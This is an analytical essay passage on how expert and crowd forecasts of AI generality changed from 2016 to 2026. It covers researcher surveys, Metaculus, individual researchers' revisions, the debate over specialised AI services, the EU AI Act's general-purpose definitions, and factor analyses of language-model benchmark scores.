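Forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on MATH and MMLU. They did not have to predict whether one model could attempt every subject in MMLU, because GPT-3 had already done so by the time of the Hypermind contest. Forecasters overestimated the speed of progress on laundry and *StarCraft*.

In 2016 each AI application seemed to need its own methods, and the White House report wrongly treated this as a lasting obstacle to generality. Less than three years later, GPT-2 attempted translation, summaries and trivia with a single method. The report's date was not a mistake, since its 20 years don't end until October 2036 and it set a very high standard. The researchers who had told White House staff to watch for one method replacing several, or for better transfer, had picked good signs. Both had appeared in language models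 by 2021, though the robot that does all the housework had not appeared.

The milestones that ChatGPT met early are harder to classify, because a predicted date doesn't show what kind of system the forecaster expected. Two researchers in 2016 might both have expected a machine to write a good school essay in 2026, one picturing a program built for essays after years of work on them, and the other a general-purpose model, trained on most of the internet, that could also answer questions and write Python code. They would have been about equally wrong about the date and received the same Brier score, even though only the first was wrong about generality.

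We can't tell from the surveys how many respondents were like each of these researchers. Each respondent received four of the 32 tasks at random and predicted separately when AI would be able to do each one. Someone who expected a single system to do many of the tasks would have expected the dates to be close together, but four answers are too few to show this pattern, and people might give similar dates to similar tasks anyway. Grace and colleagues would have learned much more by also asking how many of the other 31 tasks the first system to write a good school essay would be able to do.

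## 2022 to 2023: How far forecasts moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4

Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in October 2023. They still asked when machines would do each task, not how many tasks one machine would do, but the timing was good for measuring a change of opinion. The previous survey had closed in August 2022, and by the time of the new one ChatGPT had been public for almost a year and GPT-4 for seven months. The team invited everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the people they reached.

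In the 2023 survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved by only one year. The year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116. The year for a 10% chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

Forecasts for particular tasks seem to have moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates came forward by an average of one year, and 11 of the dates moved later. Much of this contrast arises because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so those dates couldn't have come forward by thirteen years.

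Grace and colleagues tested how forecasts for 32 tasks had changed among the respondents who named years for fixed probabilities. Seven of the changes were statistically significant. All seven were toward earlier dates, and five were for tasks involving language or speech. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel or story moved most, by about six years, and the forecast for answering questions that have no settled answer moved by about five. Forecasts for folding laundry, assembling LEGO, playing *StarCraft* and proving publishable theorems showed no clear change. With 32 tests, one or two of the seven results could be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect from people who had spent the year watching language models.

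It is odd that the HLMI forecast moved so far, because "every task" includes physical tasks such as laundry. Perhaps respondents thought mainly of mental work when they read the question. Or perhaps they now expected the methods behind language models to eventually work on everything else, which would be a real change in their views about generality. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

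Grace and colleagues asked one new question that came close to being about breadth. About 81% of those who answered it said that by 2043 at least some leading systems would probably be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. They hadn't asked it in 2022, so the answers can't show whether forecasts changed.

### Whether minds changed or the sample did

The 2022 survey went to half the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. If researchers at the four venues added in 2023 had always expected HLMI sooner, the forecast date could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

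Grace and colleagues checked whether the added venues explained the change by splitting the 2023 respondents into those who had published at the original two conferences and those who had not. The two groups' 50% years were about three months apart for HLMI and 6.3 years apart for FAOL, which is small compared with the 48-year shift in FAOL. On most tasks the groups differed by less than six months. The added venues therefore explain almost none of the change in HLMI and at most a small part of the change in FAOL.

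Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, but even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would have brought the overall forecast forward by only about two years. The question's wording still mattered a great deal in 2023, but it doesn't explain the shift either. Even the half of respondents who got the wording that tends to produce later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

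So opinion in the field probably did change. But the survey didn't follow the same people from year to year, so it can't show how many individuals revised their forecasts, or why.

### Two similar end points, 69 years apart

In 2022, the years by which respondents gave HLMI and FAOL a 50% chance were 104 years apart. The gap had narrowed by 2023, but it was still about five times as large as the shift in the HLMI forecast that made the survey newsworthy.

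Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Members of the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a late date for the automation of all jobs.

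Grace and colleagues had also suggested that people might think of physical work when they read about occupations. The answers about which occupation would be automated last count somewhat against this. Computing and mathematics received the most answers, with 91, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. People thinking mainly of physical work would presumably have named manual jobs such as roofing first. These respondents seem to have found it easiest to imagine obstacles in work like their own.

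A third method gave a date close to the one for HLMI. The researchers asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it, then extrapolated from that rate. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, the whole distance would take 25. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This weakly supports the earlier date, but it is not evidence about generality, since each area could reach human level with its own specialised systems.

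The medians are therefore more useful for comparing answers to the same question over time than for predicting dates. Comparing the 2022 forecast for HLMI with the 2023 forecast for FAOL, for example, would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT led researchers to move their forecasts 56 years later.

### What moved on Metaculus before ChatGPT

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers whenever they like, so the site gives a better idea of when opinion moved. Its question about a single unified system opened in January 2020 and is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Under its original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it required one system to do four things:

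- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
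- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could easily do all of these four tasks. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, an April 2022 forum discussion, Ryan Carey pointed out that the tasks were already almost solved and that a system doing all of them would still be far from automating all human work. The Metaculus question is therefore a poor guide to HLMI, but it is a better guide to expected breadth than anything in the researchers' survey, because much of the remaining difficulty was in getting one system to do all four tasks.

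The median fell, rose and then fell again. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it stood at 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had made forecasts. Greg Colbourn, another participant in the 2022 discussion, noted that it dropped to 2032 by August 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, and rose to 2047 by October 2021. If GPT-3 caused the first drop, forecasters later reversed most of it. By 20 April 2022, the median had fallen to February 2032. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported that it was a little over two years away on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, and The Decoder reported a median of January 2026.

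The median forecast came forward by about 21 years from its peak in October 2021. About 15 years of that shift happened at least seven months before ChatGPT was released, so the release can't have caused most of it.

It is harder to say what moved the forecasts. Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had treated PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in April 2022, as the equivalent of GPT-4. But in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader placed the turning point in December 2021, before PaLM, Gato or Chinchilla, and could think of nothing pivotal that had happened then. Another reader fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 onwards, found that the expected date was moving 16 years earlier with each year that passed, and calculated that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. A third replied that the same data could show one steep revision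 in early 2022 and little change since.

Metaculus also has a sampling problem. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747, and some of the movement in the median may have come from newcomers. The site gives recent forecasts more weight, so a group of new forecasts about the size of the square root of the total, or about 27 for 747 forecasters, can move the median substantially. The median later moved the other way, and by July 2025 it was back to May 2027.

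### Researchers who revised their views

Individual researchers gave reasons for their forecasts, which medians don't show. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Grace and colleagues note that such AI is not necessarily general. Cotra's 2020 model used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the model's median as 2052. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

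Cotra moved her forecast earlier partly because larger models had kept improving, and partly because she had come to think that a transformative system could be less general than she had assumed. She now thought it might be enough for AI to automate AI research, which would speed up everything else. She also became less convinced that such a system would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, a requirement that had made training look much more expensive.

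Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. That week he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

His date is about speed, but the reasons he gave *MIT Technology Review* were mostly about breadth and learning. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and GPT-4, by his estimate, had a trillion at most, yet it knew far more than any one person. He concluded that its learning method might be better than the brain's. He was also impressed by how quickly a trained language model could learn a new task, which people had considered a human advantage. And identical copies of a network can learn different things and then share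 them directly, which people can't do. Yudkowsky's old objection that two AIs would form incompatible concepts doesn't apply here, because the copies start with the same weights.

Hinton's comparison with the brain is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge shows that the network stores information compactly, but not that it needs little experience to learn. Chollet would have counted the amount of training data against GPT-4.

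Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, mainly changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the following month he wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. He was struck by systems that could pass for a person in conversation. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be a few years or decades away. Bengio had argued since at least 2019 that neural networks lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. He still held that view in 2023, but was less sure that adding this ability would take long.

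Douglas Hofstadter, who had been so wrong about chess, was shocked in large part by how simple the method was. In June 2022 he was still publishing GPT-3's answers to absurd questions in *The Economist*, such as the date it gave for when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. A year later, in a podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a system perceives and represents itself. A language model produces each word by passing signals through the network in one direction, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that.

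The model arguably does have a kind of loop, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. But Hofstadter had thought such a design too simple to produce the breadth he now saw, which Deep Blue, for all its skill at chess, had lacked. He wasn't much impressed by the model's writing. In *The Atlantic* that July, he complained that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

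Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published a blog post in 2008 called *The Singularity Is Far*. He joined OpenAI in June 2022 to work on safety, so his view had also begun to change before ChatGPT. In an early 2024 lecture on whether people would remain special, he recalled that neural networks were already familiar when he was a student in the 1990s but hadn't worked very well. The writer Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machines would catch up with people once computers were powerful enough. Aaronson had found this absurd because it left out how the machines would think, but he now conceded that scale had achieved much of what Kurzweil expected. Aaronson had thought that researchers would need to understand intelligence before they could build a broadly capable system, so he revised his view of the method more than his view of the dates.

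### Researchers who did not

Many people saw the same models and didn't change their forecasts. In one of the first replies to Leong's post, a commenter called titotal predicted no AGI within ten years and an AI bubble in the meantime. The well-known researchers Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell each gave detailed reasons for not changing their forecasts.

In February 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called large language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He didn't deny that they were useful or that they handled many language tasks, but he argued that most of what people and animals know about the world isn't in text, and that a system needs to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He also disliked the term AGI because he considered human intelligence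 quite specialised.

In talks that spring he added a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of leaving the set of acceptable answers with each piece of text it produces, the chance that an answer of n pieces is still acceptable is

P = (1 − e)^n

If each piece of text has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 37% for 100 pieces and less than 1% for 500. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the chance of error stays the same and that no error can be repaired. The formula doesn't fit a model that writes a wrong step in a calculation and then corrects it. So the argument shows that long answers are risky for a model that can't recover from mistakes, but the dispute was about whether larger models could learn to recover.

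One of LeCun's more specific claims, made on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, was that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. GPT-4 could answer questions about this. That counts against his view of what text contains, though answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move one.

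On Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4's release, Marcus predicted that the model would still make things up, reason unreliably about the physical world and be hard to control. He added that it would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks, and that language models would eventually prove to be one part of such a system. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors. Marcus deserves credit for these predictions, although they were fairly safe, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT had the same faults. He said much less about which new tasks GPT-4 would manage, and his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* would not have prepared readers for how many there were.

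In May 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. To count as AGI, a machine would have to pass at least three of Marcus's five tests, which included understanding a film well enough to answer questions about it and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't take the bet. Marcus still signed the same open letter as Bengio, because he thought widely used but unreliable systems were dangerous whether or not they were leading to general intelligence.

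Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former student of Hofstadter's, questioned whether the evidence of breadth was as good as it looked. A person who passes an exam can usually apply the same knowledge elsewhere, but a language model may have seen similar questions in training or relied on the wording. In early 2023 a professor at the Wharton business school reported that ChatGPT would have passed his final exam. Mitchell took a question on which he had given it top marks and wrote a new one that required the same reasoning in a different setting. ChatGPT got it wrong. She tested only one question, on an older model than GPT-4, but the gap she identified in the evidence was real, because a long list of passed exams doesn't show how well a model would do if the questions were worded differently.

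Later that year, she and her colleagues tested GPT-4 more systematically with puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles were meant to be easy and used basic ideas such as "inside" or "above". People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved about 33%. GPT-4 received the grids as text, which might have been a handicap, but a version that accepted images did even worse on the simplest puzzles.

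## 2021 to 2026: Reassessing the forecast of specialised AI systems

Mitchell's puzzles gave good reason to doubt that GPT-4 had mastered everything it could talk about. But they didn't support the forecast of a separate system for each kind of task, because GPT-4 was a single system that attempted many kinds, even if unreliably. Drexler had published his forecast of task-focused AI services a month before GPT-2 appeared. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, reassessed it. He still agreed with many parts of the report, but thought it had neglected foundation models and that these changed the economics of the whole scheme.

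Barnett took the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power, and that automation would spread slowly through the economy to those that needed the most. He admitted that Drexler may not have intended this. The approach was reasonable in 2018, when training took little computing power, but it would be extremely wasteful if each model needed around 10^25 arithmetic operations to perform adequately. Developers had instead learned to train one model on a broad mixture of data and then adapt it to each task with little extra computing.

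### What a shared model saves

Barnett illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, but developers can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and another $1 billion adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, automating n tasks costs 1,000 × n by the first method and 999 + n by the second.

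| Tasks automated | Each trained from scratch | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The methods cost the same for a single task, but the general model's average cost falls to about $11 billion per task by the hundredth.

This reasoning assumes that the general model is cheap to adapt to every task. Suppose it is no help with ten of the 100 tasks, and each of those still costs $1 trillion. The total rises to about $11.1 trillion, and developers spend nine-tenths of it on those ten tasks. The general model still saves money, but automation would come quickly for most work and slowly for the rest. Of the tasks in the 2016 forecasts, laboratories had reached the writing and coding ones by 2023 but not laundry, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

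Barnett also concluded that once somebody has paid for the general model, the economy could go from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything in a short time. Hanson had thought such a large single innovation unlikely. But Barnett acknowledged that a general model can also arrive gradually. GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly all of them would take between five and ten tenfold increases in training computation, or a factor of between a hundred thousand and ten billion. The argument for sharing costs is therefore much stronger than the argument for a sudden change.

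He still expected people to use specialised systems. A general model costs more to run than a small one, so a company that only needs translations will want a smaller model made for that job. A chief executive's work draws on so many abilities that cutting down a model to do it would probably cost more than it saved. In this revised forecast, developers specialise their systems after the expensive part of training, and most of the systems people use are derived from a few shared models.

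Barnett's description is a little unfair to Drexler's original forecast, because Drexler also wanted to reuse trained components in many products so that developers would not have to train systems on the same knowledge twice. But he had not expected the shared component to be a single general model.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Barnett gave Drexler particular credit for predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought Drexler had got this wrong. Drexler had described modular services that companies would combine as they combine software products. Kokotajlo argued that AI could have developed that way, but that by 2023 there were three big laboratories with three big models.

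He considered the millions of copies of ChatGPT irrelevant, since nobody had doubted that software could be copied. The copies had the same memories and the same values, except for any values that came from the prompt. An upgrade applied to all of them. He saw no sign of the differences that would make it natural to describe them as a society of separate AIs.

Barnett accepted that GPT-4 was very general and not very modular, and that this counted against Drexler. But he didn't accept that it acted as a unit, since it didn't make long-term plans with its other copies. It took a request, answered and stopped. LessWrong's reference page on Drexler's idea, *AI Services (CAIS)*, defines an AI service in similar terms, as a system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time.

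Kokotajlo replied that Barnett was retreating to a claim that was easier to defend. I think they were mostly answering different questions, and they agreed on the question about generality.

 

A collection of identical copies is still one general-purpose model, whether the copies cooperate perfectly or not at all. Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if the world filled up with millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, which would be somewhat like Drexler's forecast. He didn't expect this to happen and offered to bet against it.

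### Drexler's later views

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and thought that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology could now provide many of them. He conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that putting every ability into one system would only hide the complexity.

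His defence was that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit a broad model to a role with fine-tuning or a suitable prompt. This is true, but the defence makes the forecast harder to test. If a general model adapted to a role counts as a specialised service, almost any use of AI would confirm the AI-services model.

Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, made the stronger claim that developers would have good reason to train many specialised models. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, and developers increase the text in proportion to the weights, so computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion weights could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The hundred models would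 have ten times as many weights in total as the large one, and each would be cheaper to run.

The calculation is right, but it doesn't account for what text the models train on. Each of the hundred models trains on a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they train on ten times as much. If all that text is different, somebody has to find it and sort it by subject. If much of it is the same, because a cardiology model also has to learn English and arithmetic, the developers use compute to teach the same material a hundred times, and much of the models' extra capacity holds duplicates. Barnett had pointed out this waste. Fine-tuning avoids some of it, as Drexler noted, but only because somebody has already trained a broader model.

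Drexler acknowledged that specialised models had produced limited results so far. He attributed this to a shortage of people who understood both machine learning and a field such as cardiology, and expected AI assistants to make up for it. He wrote that in 2019 he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models. In his revised view, "generality itself becomes a specialty", with large models interpreting requests and coordinating the work while smaller ones provide speed and detailed knowledge.

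### What the multi-agent products show

One of his examples was Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain their own AI models. Biomni is made of separate parts, and Drexler had said in 2019 that some components would coordinate others.

Some parts matter much more than others, though. Biomni could do slightly less if it lost one database, but without the language model it would be a large collection of tools that a biologist would have to know how to use. In the example of the ten tests, a small program could send each test to the right specialist because it only had to recognise those ten. A coordinator that can interpret any request from a biologist, plan the steps and make sense of the results is already a broad system.

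Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the same arrangement from a user's point of view in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). He would set several research agents going before a walk and come back to reports on solar panel prices or the history of seatbelts. He estimated that each report would have taken him a week. He also asked Claude to build a search system for his newsletter archive. In under an hour, it had collected the pages, installed the software and made an interface. Previously, it could do these steps only one at a time.

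This is one enthusiastic account by someone whose employer sells the product. If it is accurate, the archive job is better evidence that one system can do many kinds of work than that specialised systems divide the work between them. Yet Clark credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than a single independent agent. Clark may be right, since several agents were doing separate, limited jobs for him. Copies of the same model with different instructions could also divide the work this way.

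Drexler himself went further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays. He wrote that compound systems with many components "have become dominant" and that his framework had anticipated this. He cited a February 2024 article from Berkeley AI Research, which claimed only that such systems were increasingly producing the best results. The evidence in his 2025 essay is weaker still, because its list of companies adopting the approach is a footnote that a language model wrote and he hadn't checked. The footnote warns readers not to cite it as fact.

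The products of 2025 and 2026 show that Drexler was right that developers would build large systems by connecting parts with limited jobs. But he was wrong to expect generality to come from combining services that were not general individually. The systems that exist mostly depend on a model that was already general on its own.

### Scoring Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2023, a reviewer assessed the older dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky in a similar way. The reviewer looked for predictions that later events could test and asked, for each one, whose readers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

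| Question | Whose view did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc's hand-written knowledge a promising approach? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI software come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, narrowly |
| Could AI systems easily share what they learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Did progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson, who gave it more weight |
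| Would AI need the content of human culture? | Unclear |
| Would a few insights be enough? | Unclear |

The reviewer gave Hanson a slight edge overall, but thought a reader who cared a lot about Cyc could call it a draw.

Many readers disagreed, often about what had happened as well as what the two men had meant. On sharing, the reviewer pointed out that developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. One reader thought Yudkowsky was right on this point, because laboratories mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Another noted that averaging usually works only for networks that began training together, which rules out most pairs of large language models.

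Yudkowsky had thought a desktop computer from 2008 could run a human-level mind, and the reviewer counted the enormous training runs of the following decade against him. A reader replied that if somebody had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without today's chips, researchers might have got quite far with them, which would mean that a lack of ideas had been the real obstacle.

Another reader objected to treating Cyc as one item among several. He understood Hanson to admire Cyc because Hanson believed that intelligence needs a lot of separate engineering for different skills. If so, general-purpose language models refuted Hanson's central belief, not just one example. This objection goes too far, since Hanson also correctly expected machines to need huge amounts of content and computing power. But it does identify Cyc as the item that matters most for generality.

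None of the three items that Hanson won is about how many tasks one system can do. On that question, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine to replace a person in a demanding job, such as biological research, without building something that could also learn many other jobs. The reviewer thought it was too early to judge this, because no system could yet plan over the long periods such a job requires. Still, the first systems to write decent essays could also program and answer trivia questions, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation than to Hanson's.

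Yudkowsky later recalled arguing against Hanson that even a simple design could generalise across many domains. The reviewer searched the record of the debate for this argument and couldn't find it.

### How the European Union changed its definition

EU legislators had to make a similar revision. The European Commission's AI Act proposal of 21 April 2021 treated AI systems much like other products. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, criticised the proposal for relying heavily on a system's intended purpose, which helped determine whether it counted as high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces the idea to product safety law and gives its legal definition as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had many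 duties, while one selling film recommendations would have had very few.

This works well if each system has one job. The Commission's lawyers wrote a law for specialised systems almost a year after GPT-3, but that doesn't prove they expected AI to stay specialised, because they were adapting rules they already had.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired it, proposed a new article. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying text, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would not in itself create any duties. The text's examples were functions such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. "General purpose" here meant something like one of Drexler's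 reusable components. A program that could only translate might have qualified, because many different products could use it.

The exemption didn't last. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reported in May that France, the next chair, was considering changes and that committees of the European Parliament had proposed their own. By September the Czech presidency had circulated a text that reversed the Slovenian approach. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the new text would make general-purpose AI meet most of the Act's requirements before going on sale, whatever its use. Much of this change came before ChatGPT, as it did with the Metaculus forecasts.

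*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators and that the Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose systems. The draft defined foundation models separately and was meant to address risks early in development, regardless of the final application. France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted parts of the Parliament's approach that autumn, and negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

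The final Act, published in July 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do many different tasks competently. This definition is based on what a model can do, whereas the 2021 proposal focused on what its maker intended it for. Gstrein and colleagues explain that such models got their own chapter because they didn't fit any of the risk categories. Their developers must, among other things, give documentation to companies that build products on them. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that Barnett used, have extra duties. The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

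The Act kept its purpose-based rules for applications, so it now has one set of rules for general models and another for the specialised products that companies make from them. This division is close to Barnett's revised version of the AI-services model.

To explain how to recognise significant generality, the European Commission points to a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act. The recital suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion weights and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of its training data. Taken literally, this would include GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights but summarised news articles poorly.

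## 2023 to 2026: Whether broad test scores reflect one common ability

The EU's recital uses a model's size as a sign of its generality. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft instead used the range of things GPT-4 could do, arguing in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that it showed early signs of general intelligence. Wu, Qiu and colleagues cite two of their examples in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). A language model could write code that drew recognisable objects, and it could rework melodies without being trained specifically on music.

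Such a list is good evidence of breadth, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explained why the results are hard to interpret. People can put almost any task into words, so a language model can attempt almost any task, and researchers can test only a tiny sample. They usually choose tests that matter for people, such as professional exams. These tests show where a model's abilities overlap with people's, but can easily miss weaknesses that people don't have. Mitchell had made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's exam results.

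A list of successes also doesn't show whether they have a common cause. GPT-4 might have one broad ability that it applies to drawing, music and law, or it might have learned many separate skills from different kinds of web page. Some researchers tried to find out by comparing the scores of many models on many tests.

### How one factor can account for many scores

For a century, psychologists have studied whether people's test scores reflect one common ability. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, as Yudkowsky had pointed out to Hanson. The average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relationship. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain these correlations. In people, the largest factor usually accounts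 for 40 to 50% of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ from person to person. To study AI, researchers treat each model as a person taking the tests.

Principal component analysis is a closely related method with simpler arithmetic. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. Suppose there are k tests, and each pair has the same correlation r. First rescale every test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance k. With equal correlations, the best sum gives every test the same weight. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√k. The variance of this sum is 1 + (k − 1)r, and its share of the total is

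(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82%, of the variance in scores, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated. When the correlations differ, using their average in the formula gives the first component's minimum share. A large first component therefore adds little to the fact that the scores rise and fall together.

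Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to a public set of test results and concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic". Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found a strong general factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components to summarise the performance of existing models so that they could predict that of new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, applied the same method to newer, harder tests.

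| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, which together explain 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor that explains 66%, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | A first component that explains nearly 80%; the first three explain about 97% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | A first component that explains about half, and a borderline second one |

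These results are more consistent than they seem. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the average correlation between tests was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. But they rotated their factors, which means they divided the explained variance so that each factor matched a recognisable group of tests: comprehension, reasoning and predicting ordinary text. No factor explained more than 33%. The factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. Someone else could have described the same data as one general ability with three branches.

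The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tests measured how well a model handles ordinary English text, which is close to what pretraining teaches. Two models, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, did best on these tests but were mediocre at comprehension and reasoning, so this ability came out as a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests. Nine of their 12 scores came from different parts of MMLU, the exam collection on which forecasters had tried to predict scores in 2021. The three scores that measured general knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and tests that similar could hardly have produced many factors.

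The statistics also leave the number of factors uncertain. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, but that model gave impossible results. A standard check suggested a single factor, but that fitted the data poorly, and they reached their final model only after several adjustments. Burnell and colleagues' model also fitted poorly, which they expected with only 29 language models. However, a second method, better suited to small samples, gave much the same three groups.

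More recent work has again found a strong first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests and found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a fault in the tests, because many of them measure the same thing.

None of these percentages measures breadth. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A group of models that could only answer school quizzes might have a very large general factor.

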